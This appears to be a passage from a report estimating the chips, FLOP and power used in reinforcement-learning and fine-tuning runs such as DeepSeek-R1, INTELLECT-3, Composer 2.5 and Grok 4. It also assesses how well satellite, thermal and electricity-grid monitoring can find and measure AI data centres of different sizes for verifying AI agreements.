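Next, the system scores the attempts. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and a small language model rechecks answers that the program rejects. For a programming problem, the system runs the code on up to 15 test cases in a sandbox, which is isolated so that faulty code can do no harm. Software engineering tasks take longer because the model can use up to 200 turns to read files, edit them and run commands before the system tests its solution.

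The system then compares each score with the average for the same problem. If a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt therefore gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the problem contributes nothing, so Prime Intellect discards it. The system then sends the updated parameters to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

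Developers can use the same chips for each phase of training in turn, or give each job its own chips. DeepSeek used the same 512 chips for every phase of R1's training, unloading the model from the chips' memory at the end of one phase to make room for the next. Prime Intellect used 44 servers to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips for generation and 16 for updates. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with AMD chips, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describe separate groups of chips.

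Using separate groups of chips for generation and training lets both run at once, but the generating chips then work with a slightly out-of-date model. Prime Intellect throws away any attempt that spans more than eight versions of the model.

### Why generation needs so many chips

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. But generation used 73% of the chips in INTELLECT-3's RL run and 80% in the runs by Khatri and colleagues. If the training chips learned from every token, each generating chip did about an eighth as much arithmetic as a training chip in INTELLECT-3's run, and about a twelfth as much in Khatri and colleagues' runs.

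Generation uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training mainly because a model writes one token at a time. In ordinary training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens together. During generation, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations for each attempt in progress, so the chip needs to work on around 300 attempts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each attempt also needs memory to store data about all its earlier tokens, and attempts tens of thousands of tokens long quickly use up the space.

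Some attempts also take much longer than others. If the system waits for the slowest one before starting the next batch, many chips sit idle. Prime Intellect starts a new attempt as soon as one finishes and updates the model while other attempts are still running. A step took about 1,500 seconds with this method, and more than twice as long without the updates partway through.

We can roughly estimate utilisation for an entire RL run from published figures. In most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the first thousand steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours on GB200s, which have about the same 16-bit peak as the GB300. Each step had 768 attempts of at most 14,000 tokens, on a model with 8 billion parameters. At 8 operations per parameter per token, a thousand steps need at most 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The chips could have performed 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP in that time at their peak rate, so utilisation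 was about 5% at most, compared with around 40% for a large pretraining run.

For INTELLECT-3, the same method gives a utilisation of at most 4%. This leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones. Attention may take about three times as much computation as everything else when an attempt fills all 65,536 tokens. Including it would raise utilisation to only about 15% even if every attempt were that long, and many must have stopped well short of the limit.

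It is reasonable to assume that RL runs achieve 5 to 10% of their chips' peak FLOP/s. At that utilization, an RL run needs four to eight times as many chips as a pretraining run with the same FLOP and duration. An RL run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would take 13,000 to 26,000 H100s and 22 to 44 MW, compared with 5.5 MW for pretraining. The largest companies may achieve higher utilization, because they serve models to millions of users and have worked hard on efficient generation, but none of them has published figures that would confirm this.

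Scoring requires additional equipment. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at a time for its programming problems and aimed to fit 256 on each ordinary, GPU-free server, which implies about 16 servers. At perhaps a kilowatt each, they added only 2% to the power of the RL run.

### Why generation needs less fast networking

In pretraining, all the chips must combine their corrections at every step, and a step usually takes seconds, so developers build large clusters with very fast links throughout. The training chips in an RL run also need very fast links, and Prime Intellect's servers had network links of 400 gigabits per second.

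The generating chips need far less communication, because each server can work on its attempts without exchanging data with the others. Prime Intellect first tried to coordinate its generating servers as a single system, but performance soon stopped improving as it added more. The company then ran each server independently, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers.

Those servers send finished attempts to the training chips and receive updated parameters in return. The attempts amount to about a gigabyte of text per step even if every one reaches the maximum length. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, so a 16-bit copy takes up 212 GB. Sending one copy every 1,500 seconds averages 1.1 gigabits per second, less than 0.3% of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link. A 10-gigabit connection could deliver the copy in about three minutes.

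Larger models reduce this freedom somewhat. DeepSeek spread the 671-billion-parameter R1 across several servers during generation, and servers that share one copy of a model need fast links to each other. But groups of servers can still work independently. Prime Intellect's design allows generation across several clusters, and the company had trained an earlier model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), by RL on machines scattered around the world.

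### Published reinforcement learning runs

The clearest public figures are for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason almost entirely through RL, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 more hours on the same number of chips. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, with 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. At 1.7 kW per chip, the cluster needed about 0.9 MW. The two runs would have taken less than 12 days back to back. The total leaves out experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older chips.

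Khatri and colleagues describe R1-Zero's RL as 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which is the ratio of 100,000 GPU-hours to 2.66 million. Counting all 147,000 GPU-hours raises it to 5.5%. The share of FLOP is probably lower, because the chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. At 5 to 10% utilisation, 147,000 GPU-hours amount to 3 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 to 1.6% of the FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 started.

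The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which looks too high. Pretraining accounts for 3.3 × 10^24 of that, leaving 7 × 10^23 for post-training. But the 147,000 GPU-hours used for post-training could provide only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP even if every chip ran constantly at its full 16-bit speed. The true total is probably closer to 3.4 × 10^24, and MIRI may have rounded up.

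DeepSeek's post-training compute has risen quickly. In December 2024, the company reported 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2% of pretraining. A year later, it reported that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If the baseline is V3's original 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips drawing 3.5 MW could complete 266,000 GPU-hours in under six days.

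Academic-style research can now use as much computing capacity as R1's post-training. Khatri and colleagues, who worked at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL improves with scale. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. They say a single run used 80 GB200s, so this one would have lasted 52 days. Peak power for 80 chips is about 170 kW using an "all-in" figure near 2.1 kW per chip, or up to 230 kW using the higher factors for the GB200. Since each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H800, this run had more raw computing capacity than all of R1's post-training, at about a quarter of the power.

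INTELLECT-3 used even more. Prime Intellect had 512 H200s for two months, or up to 740,000 GPU-hours, but that total also covers fine-tuning and many experiments. The RL run used 480 of the chips and needed about 0.8 MW. Each step took 200 GPU-hours. Scores on several reasoning tests were still rising when the company stopped the run, so more training could have improved the model further.

All of these RL runs would fit in a 1 MW site. The 10^25 FLOP pretraining run needs more than 5 MW over 90 days, although DeepSeek-V3's pretraining needed 3.5 MW, only four times as much as R1's RL.

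### Composer 2.5

Developers of commercial models have gone well beyond 1 MW. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5 and states that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training. For the previous version, Composer 2, a Cursor developer put the base model's share at about a quarter, according to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a post on a personal website, which leaves about three quarters for Cursor's own training.

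Cursor has not published the number of chips or FLOP, but the base model's share of the total compute allows an estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide to the model, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the Kimi base. With 32 billion active parameters, training on that many tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot has said that it built K2.5 by training the original K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which would bring the base to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the base is 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor's own training took 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^25.

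The upper total matches the 10^25.6 FLOP that *Power & grid demand* reproduces from Epoch AI's data. This is weak support, because Epoch AI may well have derived that figure the same way. But even the lower estimate puts the compute for Cursor's additional training at five times that used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, and the higher estimate is close to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Only part of this was RL. For Composer 2, Cursor first continued pretraining on a large amount of code, using B300 chips and 8-bit numbers, and briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. It then ran RL on simulated coding sessions, updating all the parameters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way. Cursor has not disclosed how it divided the compute among the stages.

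The power needed depends heavily on the split. At ordinary pretraining efficiency, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days takes about 11,000 H100s and 18 MW. If nearly all of that compute was RL at 10% utilisation, Cursor would have needed about 43,000 H100s and 73 MW over the same period. The lower FLOP estimate halves these figures, so the plausible range is about 9 to 73 MW. The true figure may be near the bottom of that range if Cursor's 85% is a share of chip time rather than FLOP.

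In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor announced that it was training a new model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute and the Colossus 2 data centre. If the baseline is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the new model would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 3. That total includes pretraining, and Cursor has not said how much of it is RL.

### Grok 4

The largest publicly known RL run is probably Grok 4's. xAI said at the model's launch that it used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL at the scale of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, citing xAI, report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. They report a similar increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

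Epoch AI's total of 246 million H100-hours includes no separate figure for RL, and "at the scale of pretraining" is too imprecise to supply one. If RL was half of that total, it would have taken 123 million H100-hours, more than 800 times as many GPU-hours as all of R1's post-training. It would have lasted 26 days on 200,000 chips, or 51 days on 100,000.

The share could be much smaller. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if Grok 4 started from Grok 3's base model, only a fifth of its compute came later. A fifth of the chip time is 49 million H100-hours, or about ten days on 200,000 chips. But a small error in either estimate would change the difference a lot, and a fifth of the FLOP might have taken far more than a fifth of the chip time.

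Peak power depends on how many chips ran at once, not on the share, so the RL stage has the same range as the whole run, 170 to 340 MW. If xAI had spread the work over 90 days, it would have needed about 39 MW for the smaller share and 97 MW for the larger one.

RL compute can't keep growing tenfold with each generation. If it starts at 5% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 50% and a second to 500%. RL would then face the same limits on chips and power as pretraining.

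### How far the sizes overlap

Most fine-tuning runs are still far smaller than any frontier pretraining run. A job on a few servers draws tens of kilowatts, and a larger one may need a few hundred kilowatts for several hours. Published RL runs such as R1's draw around 1 MW, which is closer to the pretraining of a small model. Commercial runs overlap completely with pretraining runs in size. Composer 2.5's additional training probably needed more power than a 90-day pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4's RL may have used as much as Grok 3's pretraining.

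An observer who finds a 50 MW cluster therefore can't conclude from its size that someone is pretraining a model there. Important work can also happen on a small cluster. R1's gains in reasoning came from less than 12 days on 512 chips, because the expensive pretraining had already happened. Prime Intellect and Cursor started from models that Z.ai and Moonshot had pretrained and released for anyone to download.

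The table orders the examples by peak facility power, which is calculated from the number of chips in every case. "Reported" and "estimated" in the last column refer to the chip count and time.

| Run | Chips | Time | FLOP | Peak facility power | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4 H100s | 5 hours | 3 × 10^19 | 7 kW | Calculated |
| The same model and data on a full server | 8 H100s | 4 hours | 4 × 10^19 | 14 kW | Calculated |
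| s1, fine-tuning | 16 H100s | 26 minutes | Up to 10^19 | 27 kW | Reported |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest RL run | 80 GB200s | 52 days | Around 5 × 10^22 | 170–230 kW | Chips reported, time calculated |
| Kimi K2.5, full fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | 208 H100s | Minutes | 2 × 10^19 | 350 kW | Calculated |
| Khatri and colleagues, fine-tuning | 256 H100s | 4 hours | 1.5 × 10^21 | 440 kW | Chips reported, time calculated |
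| INTELLECT-3, RL | 480 H200s | Part of two months | Up to about 10^23 | 0.8 MW | Reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | 512 H800s | 12 days | 3–5 × 10^22 | 0.9 MW | Reported |
| Composer 2.5, training beyond the base model | 5,000–43,000 H100s | 90 days, assumed | 1.7–3.3 × 10^25 | 9–73 MW | Estimated |
| Grok 4, RL | 100,000–200,000 H100s | 10–51 days | 1–2.5 × 10^26 | 170–340 MW | Estimated |

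## What can satellite and aerial images detect, and down to what size?

An analyst may use satellite images to find an unreported data centre, to decide whether a known building is an AI data centre, or to estimate how much power it can draw. Size affects each task differently. Almost any commercial building is large enough to photograph, and analysts can usually estimate a big campus's power capacity to within a factor of two from good images. Searching a whole country for an unreported site is much harder, and even a perfect image may not be enough to tell what is inside a small building.

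### Finding a site

Epoch AI's public survey covered 99 AI data centres in late November 2026. Its analysts usually learn roughly where a site is from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then use images to find the exact spot. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked over the county in Google Earth, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's in New Albany, Ohio.

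Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and the contiguous United States is more than 4,000 times larger. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the US non-profit Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial images. Even at $15, one complete set of images of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay that price, but its analysts still have to interpret the images.

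The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 m by 10 m. Analysts can spot land clearing and new roofs at that resolution, but a data centre under construction looks much like a warehouse. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are a poor way to identify data centres without prior leads. Neither FAS nor Epoch AI reports how often such a search would succeed.

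### Recognising an AI data centre

To tell whether a candidate site is an AI data centre rather than a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI's analysts look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows alongside it. In the United States, the substation is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables; in China, it is often inside its own building. FAS adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

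These features are visible in images with pixels of 50 cm or less, according to FAS, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 cm or less. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 m across spans 18 pixels at 30 cm. A chiller fan, which might be 90 cm across, spans three pixels at 30 cm and fewer than two at 50 cm. Both fans are smaller than a single pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

An ordinary data centre for email or websites has the same three features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and says they may also confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Dense cooling is a partial clue, because AI servers give off much more heat per square metre, but bitcoin mines also use a lot of power in a small space. Epoch AI counts two of the three zones at Huawei's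 Horinger campus as AI facilities and excludes the third because it lacks the cooling that AI work needs.

Public records don't fully solve this problem. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a program trained to identify AI-oriented sites from public information about their infrastructure. The researchers had confirmed examples of AI sites but no reliable examples of non-AI sites, since a site with no published evidence of AI may still contain AI chips. They tested the program on companies absent from its training data. They describe it as a way to produce a list with a higher share of AI sites, not to classify any one building with certainty.

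### From fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment also gives the best estimate of power from above, because it has to remove nearly all the heat that the servers produce. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The analysts count the units at a site and calculate:

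> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, so it is between 1 and the peak PUE, the factor that converts IT power to facility power.

Epoch AI checked the first step at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. For these towers, the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 W of heat, so the listed capacity converts to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's figure.

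The match confirms the cooling capacity but not the building's power. The model's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2, which limits the cooling overhead, so 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the survey's page for the site, lists only about 79 MW per building. Spare towers may explain part of the gap, and towers also remove less heat than their rating on hot, humid days. If the lower figure is right, an estimate based on the towers alone would be more than twice the building's actual power.

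A factor of 1.4 in either direction covers 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates, so the range for an estimate of 100 MW is 71 to 140 MW. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. But Epoch AI had used those same figures to adjust the model, so it may do worse on a new site. Based on product specifications, errors could be as large as a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

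Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Analysts can catch this kind of mistake by checking other evidence. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, some based on cooling equipment and chips and others on direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. FAS reports that cooling-based estimates for xAI's original Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

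Images of fans show how much power a site can draw, but not where its average draw falls within the 60 to 80% of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW of IT power, nearly a third above the 946 MW it listed shortly before.

### Checking what companies announce

Images are most useful for following construction at a site the analyst already knows. FAS tried this in a study of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square metres. The study's author, a trained image analyst, compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with the company's statements.

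A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site, which supports Khazna's announcement the next day that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

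The earliest image is the most useful for judging whether an outsider could have found the site unaided. It shows the plot in May 2024, five months before the announcement, with some temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards. Nobody could have concluded from it that a 100 MW data centre was coming.

FAS's other case was Colossus, where the author identified the parts of a finished site. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, so the author estimated its capacity at 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered only 15. A satellite image from October shows 12.

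Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. FAS agrees that images can't show the chips, but argues that they can be used to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. It also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could show where the rows of racks will stand. The FAS study covers two well-documented sites, and its author had worked on Epoch AI's survey, so it provides little independent evidence of how well the methods would work on an unfamiliar site.

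### Huawei's Horinger site

Horinger is a better test because it is in a country where companies and local governments publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines images with company disclosures and figures on chip supply. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Two more were running by August 2026, bringing the site to 170 MW of IT power.

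The analysts judged from small details which buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, the analysts saw condensed water vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

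These judgements can change the estimate more than miscounting a fan would. Epoch AI's published estimate in February 2026 was 150 MW, but its current timeline shows only Building 1 running that month, with 42 MW.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on Epoch AI's analysis, gives 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling, one of which was not yet running. This is probably facility power, since Epoch AI projects 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings. Epoch AI checked the 286 MW figure against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures, each based on a different kind of equipment, are within about a third of one another.

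Estimating computing capacity from power requires further assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e, using chip sales and a report that about 76% of the area's rack space is occupied. Full racks would raise the figure by almost a third. The type of chip matters even more, and it can't be identified from photographs of the fans. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes another Chinese site with almost the same IT power, 169 MW, but only 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI believes it uses NVIDIA's slower H20 chips. At the standard rate, Horinger could complete 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and Zhangbei 1.0 × 10^26.

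### Thermal images

Thermal cameras can show more directly whether a site is running. They measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they also work at night. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding undeclared data centres, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little over the day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly.

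Free thermal images are too coarse for most of this. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, reports that Landsat, a US satellite programme, records surface temperature every 16 days in pixels 100 m wide. A 5 MW data centre might have four chillers of about 30 square metres each, which together cover just over 1% of one pixel. If the chillers were 15°C warmer than everything around them, the pixel would read about 0.2°C higher, a small fraction of the ordinary difference between a pale roof and a car park.

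Commercial images are much sharper. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with thermal pixels as small as 3.5 m. The same four chillers would cover about ten of those pixels. FAS thinks heat from roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at this resolution, but left the question to future research.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images show when a data centre goes live, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. The claim is plausible, but SatVu sells the images, published the claim two months before HotSat-2's launch, and gave no test results. Its example, a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, suits an investor who wants to know whether equipment is running, but it also shows that a strong heat signal doesn't identify AI.

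SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which thermal infrared can't provide. Water droplets and ice crystals in clouds absorb the radiation from the ground, as *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top instead. Thin cloud is more misleading, because the image still looks usable but the ground appears cooler than it is.

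Even a clear thermal image shows how warm surfaces are, not how much heat leaves the site. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes this point about cities, where planners often use surface temperature to measure the heat people feel. At a data centre, fans carry most of the heat away in moving air, and an evaporative tower releases much of it as water vapour, so the surfaces may be only slightly warm. Sunlight also heats them. At midday it delivers about 1 kW per square metre, or 10 MW to a one-hectare site, which is twice the heat a 5 MW data centre gives off. Night images avoid direct sunlight, but roofs and tarmac stay warm for hours after sunset.

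An analyst could therefore use thermal images to see which parts of a known campus are in use, but would struggle to estimate power use in megawatts from them. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose, and to identify cooling equipment. A drone has to fly close to the site, so this works only where someone can get near it.

Air pollution is another sign of operation at the few very large sites that burn gas nearby. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that NASA's TEMPO instrument detected pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, whose computing equipment needed nearly 1 GW at the time. TEMPO takes hourly readings across the contiguous United States, but each pixel is 2 km by 4.5 km, so it probably couldn't distinguish a small plant's exhaust from the pollution produced by roads and other industry.

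### What the survey misses

Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a survey of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's capacity. By September 2026, the survey had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44%.

Much of the remaining 55% of capacity may be in buildings that are easy to see from space but that nobody has analysed. Epoch AI generally starts with the largest sites, and most of those it covers are in the United States. With some exceptions, it also leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.

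Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many data centres under 100 MW, which are harder to find because they attract less news coverage and could add up to a significant share of the total. The cooling model also can't estimate power for some large buildings, such as those with Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans on the outside. Analysts can still recognise these buildings by their shape, as they did in Madison County. One building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as servers get denser.

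Shared buildings are also difficult to assess, because counting fans can give the capacity of a whole building but can't show which tenant's servers the fans cool. Globaia, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s belonging to SpaceXAI at a building in Atlanta whose name includes QTS, a company that rents out data-centre space. At 1.7 kW each, those chips need about 19 MW and could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 26 days.

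The user of a site may be unknown even when the site is large and well measured. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity estimated to equal 123,000 H100 chips, and lists ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the campus's chips.

### Where the limit lies

Published size limits for detection differ by a factor of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes satellite detection as reliable above 10 MW but says it might fail below that. The paper takes this threshold from earlier work and does not test it. FAS confined its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Epoch AI reports many gaps below 100 MW.

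Much of the disagreement comes from treating finding a site and recognising it as one task. For recognising a data centre at a known address, 10 MW is a reasonable lower limit, because a purpose-built one of that size needs six or seven large chillers and a row of generators, more than most buildings have. That limit is much too optimistic for a search without a tip. Even with tips, the public surveys miss sites several times larger.

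A 5 MW data centre is hard to recognise even in a clear image. A roof of 1,000 square metres covers about 11,000 pixels at 30 cm resolution, but the image would show only three or four chillers and perhaps two or three generators. Many hospitals, cold stores and large office blocks have similar equipment. The building may also not need its own substation, the third of Epoch AI's features. An operator could put the 200 racks of H100s for a 10^25 FLOP run, or the 18 racks of GB300s, in an existing building, so there would be no land clearing for a satellite to record.

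Detection is harder still because many other buildings look similar. Suppose a country has 50,000 buildings with this sort of equipment, and ten of them are unreported AI data centres. An analyst who correctly rules out 99% of the ordinary buildings still has about 500 to investigate, of which at most ten are the data centres. Far fewer buildings resemble a 100 MW site, and its construction takes a year or more, which gives analysts many chances to notice it.

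Power estimates are also rougher for small sites. If one of four chillers is a spare, counting all four overstates the cooling the site needs by a third. At a site with 60 chillers, counting a single spare overstates it by less than 2%.

For each level of facility power, the table gives the largest training run that H100s could complete in 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation and every chip on the same run. The other two columns are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume a purpose-built site that its owner has not announced.

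| Facility power | Largest run in 90 days | Finding it from images alone | Recognising it at a known address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | Likely during construction | Very likely |
| 100 MW | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Possible, but easy to miss | Likely |
| 10 MW | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Unlikely | Possible with 30 cm images |
| 5 MW | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Very unlikely | Doubtful without other evidence |
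| 1 MW | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Practically impossible | Very doubtful |

A developer could therefore complete a run well above 10^26 FLOP at a site of a size that public surveys often miss. Allowing for Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, a site that analysts measure at 100 MW could complete 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if they are right that it uses H100s.

Better cameras would help with recognition, but faster chips are making it harder. By NVIDIA's figures, a 10 MW building full of Rubin chips could complete 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit numbers, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would need no more cooling than a 10 MW building full of H100s, so the two could look the same from above.

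## What can electricity monitoring detect, and down to what size?

An electricity meter records how much power a site uses, while a satellite image allows only an estimate of how much it could use. A utility can measure a 1 MW cluster as easily as a 1,000 MW campus, but it has much more trouble recognising either as AI training, because an ordinary meter records only how much electricity flows. Outsiders without access to meter readings usually learn only about sites that use tens of megawatts or more.

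### What the utility knows and what outsiders can find out

The utility knows the customer's name and address and, for a large new connection, the maximum demand the customer requested. Utilities compare planned with actual use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025). Meter readings that frequent show a site's peak and average demand, and the day a large cluster starts or stops.

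Regional grid operators may know less than the local utility. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, may leave the studies for a new connection to the companies that own the lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, worries in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that, without clearer rules, PJM will then lack the "ongoing visibility and operational control" over large loads that it needs to keep service reliable.

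Utilities don't normally publish a customer's meter readings, so outsiders work from connection requests, permits, forecasts and regional totals. Connection requests overstate what companies will build. Many commenters to FERC complained about speculative requests and developers who apply in several places for the same project. Even a genuine request gives only an upper bound on power use, because new data centres take years to fill and their actual peak is usually well below the stated maximum, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

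Regional electricity totals reveal only the largest sites. EPRI reported in 2025 that xAI's training cluster drew 5% of the peak demand of Memphis's local utility. If the cluster drew 150 MW, the utility's peak was about 3,000 MW. A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s over 90 days would add less than 0.2% to that peak, and a small change in the weather would hide it.

Researchers can also estimate consumption without meters, but the published results are coarse. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* mentions a Harvard-led estimate that 403 very large American data centres used about 82 TWh in a year. That averages 23 MW per site, but an annual average can't show which sites trained a model or when.

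### The sizes at which rules apply

Some laws require a utility or regulator to examine large electricity users before they connect. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* makes large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them. The law was enacted in June 2025 and covers new or expanded connections where total demand at one site exceeds 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. In March 2026, the state's utility commission published draft connection standards that would also require disclosures from data centres, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. In June, the commission approved a new process for evaluating requests at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, as it announced in *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026).

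The federal threshold is not yet final. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider common rules for loads above 20 MW. The document was an advance notice, which FERC describes as an early step to gather views before it decides whether to propose a rule. Commenters suggested thresholds from 20 to 100 MW. In its June 2026 order to PJM, FERC said 50 MW looked reasonable, but only for new customers that connect at more than 69 kilovolts and don't share a connection with a power plant.

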